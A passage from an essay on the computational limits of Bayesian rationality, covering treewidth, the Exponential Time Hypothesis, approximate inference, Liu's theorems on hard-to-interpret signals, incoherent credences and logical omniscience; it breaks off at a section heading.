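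Another possibility is that evolution or learning did the computation in advance. If it only settled which policy the agent should follow, the agent still has to compute what that policy recommends in each case. If it stored the answer to every case, the agent can look the answers up, as the moisture sensor in effect does. A lookup table works for the sensor's two observations, but it can't work for people in general, who understand sentences that nobody has said before. A full table for the cupboard with 100 switches would need about $2^{1,300,000}$ entries, one for each list of rules.

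Evolution could also have prepared something more compact than a full table. Complexity theorists model this as "advice", which may take unlimited work to prepare but must have polynomial length and depend only on the size of the input. P/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with such advice, and most researchers believe it doesn't include all of NP. If they are right, no amount of preparation by evolution would let a brain of moderate size follow an NP-hard policy in every case.

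The agent might use a heuristic, a quick method that sometimes gives a different answer from the ideal one. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that the psychologist then has two contradictory theories. Where the heuristic and the ideal policy differ, an experiment can confirm at most one of them. They also show that a fast heuristic for an NP-hard function must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, unless P equals NP. If it were wrong on only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers to those in a table and use the heuristic for everything else, which would be a fast method that is always right. The errors can still be very rare, though, for instance one input in a billion at every size.

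Finally, "as if" might mean approximation with a guaranteed limit on the error. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some functions can be approximated this way, but approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network is also NP-hard in general.

Their argument succeeds against the claim that an agent could match an NP-hard policy exactly and quickly, but they overstate part of it. They write that every algorithm for an NP-hard function needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the input, which makes the computation astronomically long for all but the smallest inputs. NP-hardness doesn't imply this. Some NP-hard problems can be solved in roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, including versions of 3-SAT in which the diagram connecting variables to clauses can be drawn without crossing lines. With 400 variables this is about a million steps, which a computer can do in an instant. With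 10,000 variables it is about 10^30. So to show that a policy is out of an agent's reach, a critic also needs to know how large the agent's problems are and how fast the best algorithms run on them.

### Restricting the inputs

Van Rooij and colleagues would keep rational analysis but add a step. If the ideal function is intractable, the researcher should look for limits on the inputs that hold in ordinary life and make the function tractable. Within those limits, the restricted function agrees with the full one, so the agent behaves as if it computed the full function. It may not do so on other inputs. In their version of the bird analogy, a bird flies well in ordinary weather but may fail in a violent storm.

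For example, suppose the cupboard has 300 switches in a row and each rule mentions three neighbouring switches. The agent can count the solutions exactly by moving along the row. For each of the four combinations of the last two switches, it only needs to remember how many settings so far satisfy the rules. Each new switch can be on or off, so updating the four counts takes at most eight checks. The whole row takes fewer than 2,400 checks, while enumeration would go through $2^{300}$ settings.

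The general technique is to find a parameter $k$ that stays small in practice and an algorithm whose running time is at most

$$g(k) \times L^{c}$$

where $L$ is the size of the input, $c$ is a constant and $g$ may grow very fast. The cost then explodes only if $k$ becomes large. In the row of switches, $k$ is how far apart the switches in a single rule can be.

Wentworth and Lorell make a similar move when they say that an agent can represent a world larger than its own memory if the world has a lot of compressible structure. They too give up on some possible worlds, but their condition only concerns storing the model. A Bayesian network for a cupboard with 300 switches and 1,200 rules about arbitrary switches takes roughly 16,000 numbers, because a chain of yes-or-no variables can check the rules one at a time. The full table would have over $2^{300}$ entries, about $10^{86}$ times as many.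 Despite this compression, inference in such networks is still NP-hard.

So compressible structure alone is not enough. Wentworth and Lorell's sketch also depends on updates usually staying local, as they expect. That assumption restricts the inputs, and they would have to show that it holds for the problems people face.

One can also put the restriction into the agent's prior. If an agent gives zero probability to any world in which rules connect distant switches, its ideal policy covers only the easy cases, and a fast program can match that policy exactly. The program then fully meets the behavioural definition, but it could never learn that switch 1 and switch 200 are connected, whatever it observed.

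### Treewidth

For the row of switches, the agent only had to remember two switches at a time. Treewidth measures how much an agent has to keep track of at once in any network. To find it, we draw a line between any two variables that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then cover the diagram with overlapping groups of variables, so that every linked pair is together in at least one group, and arrange the groups in a tree, so that the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

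If each day's weather depends on the day before, a month of weather has treewidth 1, because the groups are pairs of neighbouring days. Groups of three are enough for the row of switches, so its treewidth is 2, or slightly more if the rules have variables of their own. A square grid of flower beds, with $k$ beds on each side and each bed linked to its neighbours, has treewidth $k$.

The exact method that merges variables into clusters is called the junction-tree algorithm, and these groups are its clusters. For yes-or-no variables, each group needs a table with up to $2^{w+1}$ entries, where $w$ is the width. With 1,000 variables, the total comes to roughly the following:

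| Width | Table entries for 1,000 variables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2 million |
| 20 | 2 billion |
| 50 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^33 |

Doubling the number of variables only doubles these figures, so inference takes time proportional to the size of the network if the treewidth stays below some fixed limit. An agent could then, in principle, have exact beliefs about millions of variables.

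A variable with many parents raises the treewidth, because it has to share a group with all of them. *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem for variables that depend only on how many of their parents are true. Its method doesn't link the parents to one another, and it runs in polynomial time as long as the treewidth of the original diagram is bounded. The paper also proves that inference is #P-hard even on a tree if a variable can depend on its parents through any rule that can be stated briefly. For example, if we draw an arrow from every switch straight to the lamp, the diagram is a star, which is a tree, but the lamp's rule contains the entire logic puzzle.

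Memory may be a problem as well as time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives reasons to think that exact inference needs memory that grows exponentially with treewidth, though this depends on an unproved conjecture.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Small treewidth is enough to make inference fast. Kwisthout and colleagues asked whether it is also necessary. Their answer relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant $c > 1$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least about $c^n$ steps.

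Kwisthout and colleagues started from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving values to variables so that every pair of linked variables has a permitted combination. Dániel Marx had already shown that, under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve such problems must grow almost exponentially with treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues translated them into Bayesian networks by giving each variable a uniform prior and adding, for each constraint, a variable that is true if the combination is permitted. A final variable is true if every constraint holds, so it has a positive probability of being true exactly when the problem has a solution.

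If the final variable had all the constraints as parents, the treewidth would grow with the number of constraints. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore used a series of variables that each check a few constraints, arranged along the tree of groups. This adds at most three to the treewidth, so Marx's limit also applies to inference.

The algorithms with which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 count the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in

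$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for large enough $n$ the algorithms beat $c^n$ for every $c > 1$.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". The rules share switch 2, so one can't count the solutions for each rule separately. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of $1-T$ parts switch 2 and $T$ parts switch 3. At $T = 0$ this is the original puzzle. At $T = 1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 and 1 solutions, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes along a straight line with slope −2, so going back from $T = 1$ to $T = 0$ gives the correct count of 5. Large puzzles produce curves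 instead of straight lines, and most of the work is finding enough values of $T$ at which the puzzle nearly splits.

The method counts solutions, so it also gives the exact probability for the lamp. But this doesn't help any agent that could exist. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's fastest version. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees that it beats trying all $2^n$ settings only if the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down such a puzzle. The algorithm might run faster than its proof guarantees, but the earlier estimate for Anthropic's type of algorithm is also far from practical.

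### What remains of the hardness results

Kwisthout and colleagues proved that if a certain kind of fast inference algorithm exists, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The theorem still holds, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer gives us a reason to think that the algorithm doesn't exist.

P ≠ NP alone implies the weaker conclusion that no algorithm can handle every network with treewidth above 20 in polynomial time. If one could, combining it with the junction-tree algorithm, which already handles the rest in polynomial time, would handle all networks in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Cooper's result and the hardness of planning don't depend on the refuted hypothesis either.

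Showing how fast the running time must grow requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves logic puzzles of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power of $n$. Brunner and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without increasing the size by more than a constant factor. The lamp network is such a translation. So if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm for exact inference can replace the factor $2^{w}$ in the junction-tree algorithm's running time with, for example, $2^{w^{0.99}}$.

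Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from a different assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1]. Finding $k$ people who all know one another among $n$ people seems to take time proportional to a power of $n$ that rises with $k$, and the assumption is that no algorithm can keep that power fixed. Molter shows that this assumption restores many of the old limits, with minor technical conditions. One such limit is that the time needed to find the largest set of points in a diagram with no two linked must grow exponentially with treewidth, with no saving that increases as the treewidth grows. A Bayesian network can encode this problem at almost the same treewidth, so the same limit should apply to exact inference.

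### Are there easy networks with large treewidth?

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule out a special family of networks with large treewidth for which inference is always easy. Two years earlier, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) had studied this question in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, for networks with yes-or-no variables and undirected links. They concluded that no such family exists, and their main theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

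The proof uses square grids. Any flat diagram, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing lines, fits into a large enough grid. The grid in turn fits into any diagram with large enough treewidth, if one ignores some variables and links and forces some neighbours to take the same value. Inference on flat diagrams is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any family of diagrams with growing treewidth would solve an NP-hard problem, given instructions for fitting the grid into each diagram. These instructions depend only on the size of the problem, so they count as advice, which is why the theorem assumes that P/poly doesn't contain all of NP.

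The theorem also assumed the grid-minor hypothesis, that a $g \times g$ grid fits into every diagram whose treewidth exceeds some polynomial in $g$. This was a conjecture in 2008, but Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave sharper versions of the theorem with specific growth rates, which did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009), in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, compared the assumptions behind several of these results, including a theorem by Martin Grohe on constraint satisfaction. The refutation affects them differently:

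| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for all networks (Cooper) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No family with unbounded treewidth makes constraint satisfaction easy, if variables can have any number of values (Grohe) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| No family with growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth, even for yes-or-no variables (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | P/poly does not contain NP | Stands |
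| Specific rates of growth for such families (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| Almost exponential growth with treewidth for arbitrary networks (Kwisthout and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |

Exact inference can take polynomial time even if the treewidth $w$ grows with the number of variables $n$, provided it grows slowly enough. If $w$ grows as $\log_2 n$, the factor $2^{w}$ grows in proportion to $n$, and inference takes about $n^2$ steps. An agent could therefore use a model with somewhat higher treewidth for a larger world and still update it exactly.

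Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theorem also applies only to algorithms that must work for every choice of numbers on the links. A grid of 100 by 100 flower beds has treewidth 100, but if neighbouring beds hardly influence one another, an agent can ignore most of the grid and still get nearly the right probabilities. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open whether inference remains hard when the links have limited strength. This case matters most for Wentworth and Lorell, who expect most influences in an agent's model to fade quickly.

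## How much does approximation help?

Most of the hardness results above concern agents that have to be exactly right. A bounded agent could settle for beliefs that are close to correct, or for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. In the earlier example of the gardener's vegetable bed, an error of size $\delta$ in the probability of rain lowers utility by at most $10\delta$ units, so accurate beliefs guarantee good decisions. Accurate beliefs aren't necessary, though, because an error lowers utility only if it changes the decision. Leaving the bed unwatered is best whenever the probability of rain is above 0.60, so a gardener who puts a 0.70 probability at 0.99 loses nothing.

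### Approximate beliefs

An agent that answers "one half" to every question about a probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller maximum error for every Bayesian network once the agent has observed something. Kwisthout writes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

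A small change to the cupboard with the lamp shows why. In rule mode, the lamp still lights if the random settings of the switches satisfy every rule. In test mode, it now lights only if every switch is on and ten extra coins all land heads. If $N$ settings satisfy the rules, then

$$P(\text{rule mode} \mid \text{lit}) = \frac{N}{N + 2^{-10}}$$

This is 0 if no setting satisfies the rules and more than 0.999 if any setting does. With an estimate that is off by less than 0.499, the agent could tell which is the case and so solve 3-SAT. Adding more coins extends the argument to any error limit below 0.5.

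Instead of computing the probability, the agent might try to draw a mode at random with the right frequency. Princeton's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. That doesn't help with the cupboard, because a few draws would solve the puzzle. The draws would almost always be "rule mode" if a solution existed and never otherwise.

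Estimating a probability by simulation becomes difficult when the agent has to take an observation into account. Before looking outside, an agent can estimate the probability of wet grass by simulating nights and counting how many leave the grass wet. With 50,000 simulated nights, the estimate is within 0.01 of the correct value at least 95% of the time, and the same number would be enough for a network with a million variables. After an observation, the agent can discard every simulation that doesn't match it. In the garden, 52% of simulated mornings have wet grass, so an agent that sees wet grass keeps about half of them. In a cupboard with 100 switches, where only one setting satisfies the rules and lights the lamp, an agent that sees the lamp lit would keep fewer than one simulation in 10^30.

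Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, noted that the hardness result covers networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, as in the cupboard's strict rules. When links are weaker, we can measure their strength by dividing each variable's largest conditional probability by its smallest and taking the highest ratio in the network. For the garden this is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Kwisthout reports that if this ratio and the number of observations both stay below fixed limits, sampling gives good approximations in polynomial time.

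This gives some support to Wentworth and Lorell, who expect most influences in an agent's model to be weak. But it depends on a limit on the number of observations, and people observe a great many things in a day. Without that limit, approximation is NP-hard again however weak the influences are, because many weak observations can add up to strong evidence.

Psychologists often reply to the charge that Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, objects that this is not enough. Its example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard. So is finding one whose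 probability is at least $q$, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

Modellers find that their approximate algorithms run fast and give good answers. According to the letter, this is because the inputs are easy, an explanation van Rooij and colleagues also gave for simulations of unconscious processes. That seems right about what approximation can guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often approximation fails on the inputs people actually get.

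The word "approximate" can also mean several things. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015), a diagnosis can approximate the most probable one by being nearly as probable, by naming mostly the same diseases, or by being among the ten most probable. The second most probable diagnosis may have nothing in common with the most probable. Guaranteeing any of these kinds of approximation is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee getting even one disease right unless P equals NP.

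A fourth kind of approximation is a randomised method that finds the best diagnosis with high probability. This is also intractable in general, but it can work when one diagnosis is much more probable than the others, sometimes even in networks with large treewidth. Most random draws will produce a diagnosis that has probability 0.6, but they may never produce the best of a million unlikely ones. *Approximating Bayes?* (Levy, 2025) considers three ways to understand the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each.

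### Signals that are hard to interpret

Since good decisions don't require accurate beliefs, they could be tractable where accurate beliefs are not. Liu shows that in general they aren't.

In Liu's model, the agent faces one fixed decision, with a short list of states and actions and known priors and payoffs. It then receives a signal, which is a string produced by a circuit from the state and some random bits. The agent has a complete description of the circuit, but no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Similarly, an investor may understand how a firm's condition, records, managers' choices and auditors produce its annual report, without knowing how likely this particular report would be if the firm were in trouble. Running the circuit once is quick, but calculating the likelihood of one signal may require going through every combination of random bits, and 100 bits have about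 10^30 combinations.

The size of the input is the length of the circuit's description plus the length of the signal. Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B, and the agent has to guess which is the true one. The agent's payoff is 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one.

Liu's first theorem is that an agent can tractably make the exact Bayesian choice for every circuit and signal only if one action is best in every state. The theorem assumes P ≠ PP, where PP is a class that includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all settings satisfy a logic puzzle. Everything in NP is also in PP, so P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

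In the guessing game, neither guess is best in both states. To see why choosing is hard, let $z$ be the share of settings that satisfy some puzzle, and let the circuit try one random setting. If the setting satisfies the puzzle, a bell rings with probability 0.6 in state A and 0.4 in state B. If it doesn't, the two probabilities are swapped. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(A \mid \text{bell}) = 0.4 + 0.2z$$

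So an agent that hears the bell should guess A exactly when more than half of the settings satisfy the puzzle. (Liu's full construction also rules out ties.)

But a wrong guess in such a case can matter very little. The expected payoffs of the two guesses differ by $0.4\,|z - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. If $z$ differs from one half by a single setting out of $2^{100}$, guessing wrongly lowers the expected payoff by less than $10^{-30}$ units. It seems unreasonable to ask an agent to avoid such mistakes.

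### A guarantee after every signal

Liu therefore asks for less. After every signal that can occur, the agent's expected payoff must be at least a fraction $c$ of the best available. An agent that always guesses A gets the full payoff in state A and half of it in state B, so it guarantees $c = 1/2$ without looking at the signal. Liu proves that, if P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee any more than that. For other decisions the limit is

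$$\gamma = \max_{a}\ \min_{s}\ \frac{u(a,s)}{\max_{b} u(b,s)}$$

This is the best guarantee that any single action gives by itself.

The proof uses a slightly better agent to solve puzzles. Take a puzzle with 300 switches. Fixing the first switch on or off gives two smaller puzzles. Build a circuit that tries a random setting of the first small puzzle in state A and of the second in state B. It rings a bell if the setting works. If only the first small puzzle has a solution, the bell can ring only in state A, so guessing B would earn 1 when 2 was available, which the guarantee rules out. So if the agent guesses B, the second puzzle has a solution if either does, and we can discard the first. By the same reasoning, if the agent guesses A, we can discard the second. Repeating this for each switch gives a complete setting after 300 guesses, and we can then check that setting to find out whether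 the original puzzle has a solution.

The difficulty is that the agent has to respond well even to a signal that almost never occurs. The number of signals isn't the problem, since the circuit has only two possible signals, the bell and silence.

Flipping a coin helps a little. An agent that guesses A or B at random earns 1.5 on average in either state, which is 3/4 of the best payoff. Beyond 3/4 the task is hard again, under the assumption that RP ≠ NP. (RP is the class of problems that fast randomised methods can solve if they may sometimes miss a "yes" but never report a false one.)

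### A guarantee on average

A still weaker standard depends only on the agent's average payoff over all states and signals. An agent that ignores the signal earns 1.5 on average, and one that always knew the state would earn 2, so ignoring the signal guarantees at least 3/4 of the best possible average. According to Liu's third theorem, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee a larger fraction for every circuit.

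This theorem assumes BPP ≠ SZK. BPP is the class of problems that fast randomised methods can solve with a small chance of error. One of the hardest problems in SZK is telling whether two circuits produce almost entirely different outputs or almost the same ones. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and Liu supports it by noting that several cryptosystems depend on SZK problems being hard.

In the proof, the first circuit generates the signal in state A and the second generates it in state B. If their outputs hardly overlap, the signal nearly reveals the state, and an agent that guarantees more than 3/4 of the best payoff must average clearly more than 1.5. If the outputs are nearly the same, no agent can average much more than 1.5. We could therefore tell the two kinds of circuit pair apart by running the game many times and recording the agent's payoffs. Liu's fourth theorem extends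 the result, with the same threshold and assumption, to randomised methods that only have to meet the standard with high probability.

The fractions depend on where we set the zero of utility, which is arbitrary. We could instead give a correct guess a utility of 3 and a wrong one a utility of 2. The decision would be the same, but the thresholds would become 2/3 and 5/6. But on any scale, no tractable method is guaranteed to do clearly better than ignoring the signal in every case where the signal almost fully reveals the state.

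### When sampling works

Liu also proves a positive result, which needs no assumption about complexity. The agent runs the circuit $N$ times for each state and records how often each signal appears. When the real signal arrives, the agent treats these frequencies as the likelihoods and picks the action that they favour. If there are $K$ possible signals and $m$ actions, this method achieves at least a fraction $c$ of the best average payoff, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

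$$N \ge \frac{2U^2 C}{(1-c)^2 V^2}\left(K \ln m + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the largest payoff, $V$ is the best average payoff without a signal, and $C$ is the sum of the squared prior probabilities. In the guessing game these are 2, 1.5 and 1/2. The table shows how many runs are enough for 95% of the best average payoff with 99% probability:

| Possible signals | Runs per state |
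|---|---|
| 2 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 2^100 | 6 × 10^32 |

Sampling is therefore tractable if the number of possible signals grows at most polynomially with the size of the circuit. Liu also shows that any method that relies only on a fixed set of samples needs at least this many in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that used only two signals, because in those proofs either the two actions are almost equally good or the bell almost never rings. If only one setting out of $2^{100}$ solves the puzzle, the agent will never hear the bell in its simulations and won't know what to do if it rings, but this hardly affects its average payoff.

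The average may be the wrong standard when some rare signals are important. A smoke alarm may sound once in ten years, so an agent could ignore it and still achieve 95% of the best average payoff. The agent can aim for a higher fraction, but going from 95% to 99.9% takes 2,500 times as many runs.

| What the agent has to guarantee in the guessing game | When it is tractable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
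| The best action after every signal | Never | P ≠ PP |
| A fraction $c$ of the best payoff after every signal | $c$ up to 1/2 | P ≠ NP |
| The same, for an agent that may flip coins | $c$ up to 3/4 | RP ≠ NP |
| A fraction $c$ of the best average payoff | $c$ up to 3/4 | BPP ≠ SZK |
| The same with high probability, if the possible signals are few | Any $c$ below 1 | None |

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. We don't yet know whether a deterministic method could match sampling when there are few signals, but Liu expects that one can.

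### Are the hard cases real?

These are worst-case results, as Liu accepts. They show that no single fast method handles every circuit, but many circuits may still be easy. Exact Bayesian choice may be tractable if the agent can compute the likelihoods quickly, or if a few summary numbers contain everything relevant in the signal, as in the garden example. Liu leaves open how often the hard cases arise in practice.

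This seems to me a good reply for signals from nature. It is weaker for signals from other people, since a firm with bad news has a reason to publish a report that is hard to interpret. Liu raises this possibility but doesn't prove that the tactic works. In particular, the theorems don't show that a firm could make the same information harder to extract just by generating it in a more complicated way.

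### Nearly coherent beliefs

An agent that estimates many probabilities separately may end up with estimates that conflict. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that such an agent can benefit from becoming less incoherent, even if it never becomes fully coherent, because less incoherent beliefs are generally more accurate and better guides to action.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses the example of Joshua, who gives a coin a 0.2 probability of landing heads and 0.2 of landing tails. One way to measure his incoherence is by how much money he is certain to lose. Joshua considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails. If a bookmaker buys both tickets from him, Joshua receives 40 cents and has to pay out $1 however the coin lands, so he loses 60 cents. Dividing this loss by the $2 at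 stake gives 0.30. Another way is to measure the distance from his probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.5 and 0.5.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't), so lower scores are better. Whatever happens, Joshua's score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50.

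De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that this holds more generally. For suitable measures of accuracy and incoherence, some ways of becoming less incoherent, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities, always make an agent's beliefs more accurate, whatever the truth is. Joshua becomes more accurate with every step from 0.2 towards 0.5, and his certain loss also shrinks.

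But suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. Then his probability for heads is correct, and only his probability for tails needs to change.

| Probability of heads / tails | Certain loss per dollar at stake | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
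| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 / 0.80 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

His certain loss falls equally whether he moves halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 or halfway to 0.2 and 0.8, but he can expect the second move to make him much more accurate.

Becoming coherent can even make his decisions worse. Konek offers Joshua a choice between two bets. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails. The second costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real bias, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. If Joshua goes by his 0.2 for heads, he picks the second bet, which is right. Once that number passes 1/3 on its way to 0.5, he picks the first. (If he had gone by his 0.2 for tails, he would have picked the first bet all along. Until Joshua is coherent, his choice depends on which of his beliefs he happens to consult.)

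Konek concludes that the size of an agent's guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well its beliefs guide action. Someone who gives a coin probability 0.2 of landing heads and 0.794 of landing tails is slightly incoherent, so they can be made to lose money for certain. But in every choice between two bets on the coin, they can expect to do at least as well as someone with 0.5 and 0.5. Konek proposes to measure beliefs by how far the actions based on them fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions the agent might face. For beliefs about a statement and its negation, Konek proves that some move towards coherence always improves accuracy and reduces this average shortfall, as long as the two measures are similar enough. The move can still make a particular decision turn out worse.

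A slightly incoherent agent also has to learn from new evidence. The usual argument for Bayes' rule assumes that the agent starts out coherent. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend it to incoherent agents, and require that an agent's plan for updating doesn't increase the loss a bookmaker could inflict on it. This stops the incoherence from getting worse by that measure, but small certain losses can still add up. The person with credences of 0.2 and 0.794 loses 0.6 cents on each pair of $1 tickets, which comes to $6 on a thousand pairs.

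So a nearly coherent agent does nearly as well as some coherent agent, but the coherent agent may have badly misjudged the evidence. The agent that always guesses A in Liu's game behaves exactly like a coherent agent that thinks the signals carry no information. No bookmaker can exploit it, but it gets only half the available payoff whenever the state is B. An agent can come close to the ideal Bayesian policy only if its beliefs are close to those the evidence supports, at least where its decisions depend on them.

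## Can the model handle unproved logical facts and worlds larger than the agent?

The obstacles so far came from the amount of computation a Bayesian agent needs, but two others would remain even with much faster algorithms. First, standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it believes, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Second, most proofs that Bayesian learning works assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which an agent that is a small part of the world can rarely count on.

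### A distant digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between 0.6 units of utility for certain and a ticket that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and take the ticket if it is a 1. But the computation is probably far beyond what the agent can do. The sensible choice seems to be the 0.6, because the ticket is worth about 0.5 when the digit is unknown.

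A coherent agent can't reason this way. Its probability for a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which the statement is true. The digit is the same in every logically possible world, so the agent's probability for any statement about it is either 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point using implication. If a statement about a digit of π is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because every statement implies a logical truth. A statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

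Savage raised this problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox". The philosopher Ian Hacking opened *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) with this passage and replied that the problem is entirely general, because it concerns logical consequence and not just digits.

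Hacking weakened the requirement so that an agent's probabilities have to respect an implication only once the agent knows about it. Until it has computed the digit, it may give each value a probability of one half. The statistician I. J. Good had been working on a similar idea since 1950, and later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". For example, a chess program's estimate of White's chance of winning changes as the program searches, even though no piece has moved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that such estimates can't be expected to satisfy the standard axioms, because making them do so also takes computation.

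For a single digit, though, an agent of Hacking's kind looks perfectly Bayesian. An observer can list "the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1" as two states, and the agent's bets will fit a probability of one half for each. One of these states is logically impossible, but an observer can't tell that from the agent's behaviour. The agent can also treat the output of a calculation as an observation and update on it by Bayes' rule. It still differs from the enumerating agent, which would know the digit.

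The observer then has to decide which impossible worlds to include. Dennett's advice was to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that nobody has explained how to do this. Without the revision, we would have to predict that almost every student does very well in a first-year logic exam. The logician Jaakko Hintikka suggested measuring competence by how deeply phrases such as "for every" and "there is" are nested in the sentences a person can handle. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow much harder arguments about it than about anything else, so no single level describes what that person can handle. To predict an agent's bets on logical facts, the observer needs to know which consequences the agent has worked out. That depends on the agent's program, which the behavioural definition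 was supposed to set aside.

### No program knows every theorem

Even a slow program can eventually compute any digit of π, but some probabilities for sentences of arithmetic can't be computed even with unlimited time. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. They show that no program can compute probabilities for all its sentences such that every theorem has probability 1 and, whenever two sentences provably can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

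Suppose a program could. We could then go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation, whichever keeps the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one of the two always does, and if both do, we can pick either. The resulting list would be consistent, include every theorem and settle every question of arithmetic. No program can produce such a list, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

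Mercier and colleagues also show that a program can output estimates that converge to probabilities of this kind, but nobody can tell at any stage how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such probabilities are useless to finite beings.

The theorem applies only to agents that have beliefs about all of arithmetic. If an agent's model contains only 300 yes-or-no facts, a program can compute all of its probabilities, given enough time. But an agent that reasons about what computer programs will do needs beliefs about much of arithmetic, because statements about programs translate into statements about whole numbers.

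### Prices on sentences

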